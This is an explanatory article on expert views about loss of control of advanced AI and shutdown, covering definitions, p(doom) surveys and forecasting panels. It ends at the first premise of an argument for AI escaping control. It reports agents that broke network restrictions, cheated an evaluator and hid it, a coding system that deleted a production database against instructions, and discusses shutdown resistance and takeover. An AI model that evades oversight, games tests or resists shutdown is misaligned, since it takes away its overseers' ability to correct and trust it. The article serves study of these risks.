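# Expert views on catastrophic loss of control of advanced AI and on shutdown

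## What "loss of control" and "shutdown" mean

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The worry is nearly as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. It got little attention while programs could do little that needed controlling, but became central to the debate about AI as language models improved. In 2023 several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Other researchers of equal standing think the danger is remote or that the usual way of describing it is confused.

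The dispute intensified in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down, as the Associated Press reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

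### Defining loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. They define loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A stolen model that a thief runs for his own purposes does not meet this definition, because the thief still controls it even though the developer does not. A lapse that engineers repair the same afternoon does not meet it either.

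The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), changed the end of the definition to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A few months earlier, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that "no clear path" left open whether the definition covered a situation that people could still rescue at enormous expense. The new wording does cover it. Read literally, though, it no longer covers a case in which a remedy exists that would not be extremely costly but nobody has found it yet. The two wordings give the same result for nearly all the scenarios that researchers discuss.

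Other official definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which gives developers duties to assess and reduce the risk, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss does not have to be hard to reverse. Stix and colleagues say that by this definition loss of control arguably happens already. A model that cheats to raise its test score is not under reliable direction, and neither was a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

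Whether the events of summer 2026 count as loss of control depends on the definition. For a time OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents, so the episode fits the UN wording fairly well. People then stopped the agents, so it does not meet the definition in either edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel describes the episode as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. It gives no probability or date for anything worse, and adds that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

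### Active and passive loss of control

In *active* loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising control they still have. According to Bengio and colleagues, this could happen if organisations delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful supervision, or if people trust the systems so strongly that they no longer check them. Competition adds pressure to give up oversight, because a company or government that insists on human review may fall behind one that does not.

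Some evidence supports the psychological part of this story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants on automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated recommendations. Participants labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. But a labelling task is very different from the work of a ministry, and Bengio and colleagues concede that passive scenarios have received particularly little study.

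People could cause active loss of control deliberately. Some AI researchers have argued that humanity should give way to superior machines, and a single person who believed this, or who was simply malicious, might instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders. Most research, though, concerns active loss that nobody intended. The 2026 edition lists three conditions for this: a system has the capability to undermine control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The 2025 edition listed only capability and use as key requirements. Deployment is worth listing separately because a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, regardless of how either behaves.

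The 2026 edition also moves passive loss of control into a footnote and covers some of the same material under human autonomy. This is a decision about scope and does not imply that passive loss of control is less likely. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), expects loss of control to emerge gradually, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. Gradual loss of control need not be passive, however, because a system could also undermine its overseers a little at a time.

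### Loss of control, catastrophe and extinction

Loss of control and catastrophe are different things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, whatever its cause. An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future.

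An AI system that spread from machine to machine like a computer virus, and that nobody, including its author, could recall, would almost exactly meet the definition of loss of control. Yet Bengio and colleagues point out that computer viruses have multiplied for decades without the internet collapsing. An argument that loss of control would lead to catastrophe therefore also has to show that the uncontrolled system could do enormous harm and that it would. In 2025 researchers had described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

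Suppose a person asks an AI system to help him make a biological weapon, and the system complies. Millions might die, but the user never lost control of the system, because he could have halted it at any moment and did not want to. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), also distinguishes between people who weaponise powerful AI and people who lose control of it. The distinction matters for remedies because making AI more obedient to its users does not prevent them from misusing it. If the user also orders the system to disregard every later command, including his own, he adds a deliberate loss of control to the misuse.

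The hardest case is a society that hands its decisions to AI bit by bit. Banks, courts and ministries each delegate a little more, every system does what its owners want, and every off switch works. In the early years people could take the decisions back without much difficulty, so they have not lost control, even if they seldom use it. Decades later, perhaps nobody remembers how to run the power grid without AI, and switching the systems off would bring ruin. Regaining control has then become extremely costly, although no system ever resisted. The 2026 wording therefore fits this case rather well, which is a little odd because that edition sets passive scenarios aside. If the dependence is permanent and people have no say in what happens to them, it counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Some people will object to calling a comfortable dependence a catastrophe, and that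 disagreement is more about values than about AI.

Stix and colleagues offer a graded scale of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events below about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control covers maximal and permanent outcomes such as extinction. Four of the 12 scenarios reach this last level. The scale is useful as a rough ordering, but it uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so a harm that is mild but impossible to stop, like the virus, has no place on the graph. Stix and colleagues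 also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, which excludes the example of a society that delegates too much.

### Other terms in the debate

*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or malicious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

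*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Surveys define it differently, so their forecasts of when it will arrive may not be comparable. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The fear is that this process would outpace anyone's ability to understand the results.

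*P(doom)* is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, and many do not say what period their estimate covers. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different numbers.

### Two senses of shutdown

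*System shutdown* means switching off a particular AI system. A *development halt* means that companies stop training more capable systems, for a time or until they meet set conditions. *Pacing*, which Amodei called for in September 2026, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Headlines about "shutting down AI" can refer to any of these.

System shutdown is mainly a matter of engineering and operations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) lists "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing AI agents, and lists human oversight separately. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what a system is doing and to intervene in time. The distinction matters because a stop button is of little use to an operator who cannot tell that something has gone wrong. *Shutdown resistance*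 is behaviour by which a system prevents, delays or evades its own shutdown. *Corrigibility* is, roughly, a system's tolerance of correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

Even if an AI doesn't resist shutdown, it may be unclear what to switch off. A developer can end the service if the model runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. This resembles the virus, except that whoever runs each copy may still control it.

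Whether to halt AI development is a political question that a person's view of system shutdown does not settle. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has long argued that engineers can build future systems with objectives and guardrails that keep them controllable, and he opposed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training. If shutdown is easy, a halt gives up the benefits of AI for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that a superintelligence would foresee any attempt to switch it off and act first, so they argue that people have to stop before they build one.

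These two positions are the most familiar, but others are also coherent. Someone who fears weapons more than loss of control could think system shutdown is perfectly reliable and still want a halt, because an off switch does not help if its owner does not want to use it. Someone else could distrust the off switch but oppose a halt in one country because they expect less careful developers elsewhere to take the lead.

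### Who counts as an expert

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report say that experts disagree about loss of control. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described three opinions: that it is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is modestly likely but deserves attention because the stakes are high. The 2026 edition contrasts experts who find it implausible with those who find it likely enough to merit attention, and attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Neither passage gives the number of experts who hold each view.

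"Expert" can mean several things in this debate. A machine learning researcher knows how the systems work but may never have studied how people could lose control of them. A safety researcher has studied this, but people who were already worried are more likely to enter the field. The head of an AI company sees systems before the public does but also has money at stake, which can bias both their warnings and their reassurances. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions". Forecasters may have a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has such a record on human extinction.

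The people below appear throughout the debate. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were senior advisers to the 2025 International AI Safety Report and Kapoor was one of its writers, so the report's own contributors are on different sides of the division it describes.

| Person | Role | Overall position |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Machine learning pioneer, University of Toronto | Takes an AI catastrophe seriously; told CNN that anyone's probability for it is a "gut feeling" (Axios) |
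| Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning pioneer, Université de Montréal; chair of the International AI Safety Report and co-chair of the UN panel | Sees uncontrolled AI as an unprecedented threat and wants governments to act now |
| Yann LeCun | Machine learning pioneer, founder of AMI Labs | Thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust (Axios); expects engineers to build controllable systems |
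| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, University of California, Berkeley | Thinks that machines with fixed objectives are dangerous; wants machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so defer to them |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Safety researchers, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone; demand an international halt |
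| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | Considers an AI takeover a substantial risk, but expects slower change than Yudkowsky does and has more hope for technical work |
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher, known for work at Anthropic on deceptive models | Regards the alignment of advanced systems as hard and still unsolved, and as open to experimental study |
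| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Builds frontier AI, warns that it could go catastrophically wrong, and wants the industry to slow down (Associated Press) |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist, emeritus at New York University | Doubts that language models alone lead to AGI; thinks extinction unlikely but wants strong regulation |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists; both at Princeton when they contributed to the 2025 report | See AI as a "normal technology" that institutions can keep under control; oppose policy built around superintelligence |

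## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from below 1% to above 99%. The median answers in surveys span a narrower range. The median machine learning researcher gave about 5%, and the median participant at a 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders gave 25%. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave less than 0.5% for extinction by 2100. These groups answered different questions, and the members of each group disagree a great deal.

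### Individual estimates and the posts of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

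Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). He put his own probability at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Fox Business reported the exchange on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), and CBS, the BBC and the Guardian also covered it.

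Some people thought Hubinger had blundered. Others suspected it was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But as Axios pointed out, some of the most influential people in AI had given similar numbers for years. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% had already said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

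The table below gives some of the best-known individual estimates. Most come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Everyone quoted there signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the page leaves out people who think the danger is small. The highest and lowest estimates come from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and Amodei's comes from Axios.

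| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Above 50% | "Existential threat" | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
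| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Same |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80% | "P(doom)" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | 99% | Existential catastrophe | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Below 1% | "P(doom)" | Not stated |

Christiano gave his two figures at the same time, for different outcomes. The second is more than double the first because it includes futures in which most people survive but humanity has lost something it cannot get back. Amodei's figure covers misuse as well as loss of control. In a 2023 interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That range adds the risk from the model itself to the risk from people, organisations and nation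 states, so it does not show how likely he thinks loss of control is.

People revise their estimates, and sources report them differently. Hendrycks said his own had been about 20% two years earlier. Axios reports Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% for human extinction, far below the figure in the table, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Yampolskiy's as 99.9%. Shendruk, who objects that p(doom) has no data behind it, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shortens the period by about six years.

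Some researchers decline to give a precise number. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said in 2023 that his was probably somewhere between 10% and 90%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares object for a different reason, that a single probability hides what people could do about the danger. Two people may give the same high number, one because he thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe and the other because he thinks people can but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up. Christiano avoided this problem in September 2026 by stating a condition. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

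### Surveys of machine learning researchers

Famous individuals may not be typical of their field. The best-known survey of the field is run by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

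Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The first asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The second asked about the same outcome but named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of its 661 answers was 10%. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first question. Its 655 answers had a median of 5%, but their mean was 14.4% because a minority of researchers gave much higher figures.

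The difference between the medians, 5% on the general question and 10% on the control question, deserves little weight. The higher figure for the control question is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But different people answered each question, and their answers were similar. On the general question 47% of researchers gave at least 10%, and on the control question 51% did. Because people like round numbers, that shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

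Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

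The median on this question was also 5% in 2016 and in 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so researchers did not grow steadily more alarmed up to 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

The 2023 results drew strong criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair objection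 to the broad question, but it is weaker against the three questions about extinction, whose wording contains no such assumption and whose medians were no lower.

Dietterich also doubted that most participants had analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of the survey's funders were associated with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI very seriously.

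Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the result is not due to worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants received $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace also found the same median, 5%, among participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She says that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to paying participants so that a wider range of people would reply.

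These are good answers to the charge that a few enthusiasts skewed the median, but they don't show what the other 85% would have said. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of them said one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace also concedes that it is unclear what participants were imagining. Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, so headlines about a "5% risk of extinction" may overstate what they meant.

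For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked about concerns rather than probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The response rate they report is higher, at 7.6%, because it counts everyone who began the survey. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. Most respondents (87%) thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

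O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology. But their 3% does not contradict the 5% from AI Impacts. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance in the long run may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, more participants (86%) thought the spread of false information deserved serious concern than any other scenario. The 3% also leaves out a separate category, "alignment and control", which another 4% named. The O'Donovan survey shows that existential risk was not a foremost concern for most researchers in the summer of 2024.

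There is some evidence that opinion has moved since. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the two surveys asked different people different questions, and support for slowing down doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, since a person who puts the chance at 2% might also want to slow down.

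### Forecasters and expert panels

Machine learning researchers have no special training in prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was designed to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accuracy.

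Grace and colleagues summarise its results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. There were few AI experts, so their median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10%. Still, even after months of deliberation, the AI experts' median was roughly eight times the superforecasters'.

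The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither the superforecasters' record on short-term questions nor the experts' knowledge of AI settles which group is right.

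The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members new questions every month. The panel has 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and is one of the most recent measurements available. The institute describes this round in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

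The main question concerned a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants answered it for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The medians for experts were:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
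|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's estimates depend on how fast AI progresses, so the bottom row is more relevant to readers who think rapid progress is likely, and the top row to those who don't. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe this size to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. In their written explanations, participants on both sides agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one.

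The question is an imperfect measure of loss of control because it counts deaths from misuse and leaves out permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about such an event, which suggests that the gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament had more to do with extinction than with a general belief that AI is safe.

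### People who work on AI safety

In a February 2026 survey, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

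This is five times the median for machine learning researchers, but the question does not mention AI. Most participants presumably had AI in mind, though one said most of his probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Participants also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% and said permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans of the present kind no longer existed.

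The participants wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, and on average slightly less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. This second preference came mostly from participants who expected AGI to arrive later.

People who think AI is safe seldom become leaders in AI safety, so we would expect this group to give a high figure whatever the actual risk. Critics also complained that the summit drew mainly on one cluster of opinion within the field. That could bias the result in either direction, because the under-represented may include both more pessimistic people, such as Yudkowsky's circle, and less pessimistic academic researchers.

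An experiment at Harvard University shows how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at an event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, they answered a slightly modified version of the first AI Impacts question. Their median was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience was about twice as pessimistic as the safety leaders at the summit. Part of the difference from the researchers may be due to improvements in AI in the two years between the surveys.

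### Field's survey and the two pictures of AI

None of these surveys explains why people who work on the same technology give such different numbers. Field tried to find out. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked them how strongly they agreed with nine common objections and beliefs drawn from earlier interviews with AI experts, but did not ask for a p(doom). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

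The averages in the table run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
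| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
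| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43% of participants think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must hold both opinions. The two are compatible, because a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

Safety researchers, academics and industry professionals disagree much more about whether people can always turn advanced AIs off than about whether the systems will seek to preserve themselves. All three groups lean slightly towards the view that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. But safety researchers almost unanimously reject the claim that people can always turn the systems off, while academics and industry professionals are close to neutral. Many experts apparently think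 that a system might want to keep running and that people could switch it off anyway.

Field finds two clusters of belief. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expect AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. They see future AI as more like a new species than a piece of software, and are more likely to work in AI safety.

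Field calls these two distinct worldviews, but his evidence is weaker than that phrase implies. He identified the clusters by linking answers whose correlation was 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Many participants must therefore mix beliefs from both clusters. The clusters describe two tendencies, and probably few people hold all the beliefs in either.

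Participants also chose when people should build AGI: never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while preferences in industry varied more. Those who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the claim that people can always turn AI off (an average of 3.4) than those who never wanted it (1.8). Trusting the off switch may make building AGI early seem less risky, but people who want AGI for other reasons may also find it comfortable to believe in the off switch.

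Many participants did not know basic terms from the AI safety literature. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

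Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments more than from disagreement with them. He may be right, but the correlation could have other causes. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read the safety literature, and the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and doubt that an off switch would work, could produce part of the pattern by themselves. Field's own experiment also counts somewhat against his explanation. Partway through the survey, he had most participants read a short warning about AI or other technologies, while a comparison group read a short news article that did not discuss extinction. Opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test and is unlikely to undo years of professional judgement.

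The comparison between professions includes very few safety researchers. They made up 9% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, and probably only seven of them rated the statements, because every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, in which Field also took part. If one of the seven had strongly agreed, rather than strongly disagreed, that people can always turn AI off, the group's average would have been 1.86 instead of 1.29. That would still be far below the other groups, so the direction of the difference is believable, but the exact size is unreliable. Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

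### Why the figures are hard to compare

The word "catastrophe" can cover very different amounts of harm, which helps explain why two expert panels gave such different estimates. In a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if present trends continue. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses could count as catastrophic in that study. The LEAP experts gave between 0.08% and 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, but their question required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

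Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10%, which covers about ten years, is twice the 5% that AI Impacts found for the next hundred. Spread evenly, his estimate comes to about 1% a year and theirs to about 0.05%, a twentyfold difference. But most of the risk presumably comes around the time that AI overtakes people, which many of the researchers expected to take decades. Part of the gap between Hubinger and the researchers may therefore be a disagreement about when that will happen.

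A small change in a question's form can also matter. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed. That result is often quoted alongside probabilities, but "plausible" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

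People also have difficulty with small probabilities. The researchers who ran the 2022 tournament also asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, and first showed some of them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Those who saw the examples and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers have the same difficulty, their 5% estimate might be almost meaningless.

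AI Impacts doubts it. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, also give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This seems persuasive for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but the experiment is more of a problem for polls of the general public.

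Medians also don't show how far apart experts are. In the LEAP forecasts, about half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. The median for all 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration could easily be a number that neither the concerned group nor the sceptics believed. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5%, but nearly half of researchers gave 10% or more.

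O'Donovan and colleagues would rather stop asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that the practice treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that it hides the uncertainty and variety normal in science. Dietterich wants funding for careful analysis of each risk instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly proposes trying to estimate how likely each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI is to succeed. These estimates would at least come with reasons that other people could check.

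Grace agrees that good quantitative models would be better than a poll, and she does not consider her participants' forecasts reliable. But she argues that the polls refuted the common belief that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. She also points out that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a minister who decides to regulate AI strictly, or to leave it alone, is relying on some estimate of the risk, whether or not anyone has written it down.

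## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

Most people who fear that AI will escape human control rely on some version of the same argument. It has five premises:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
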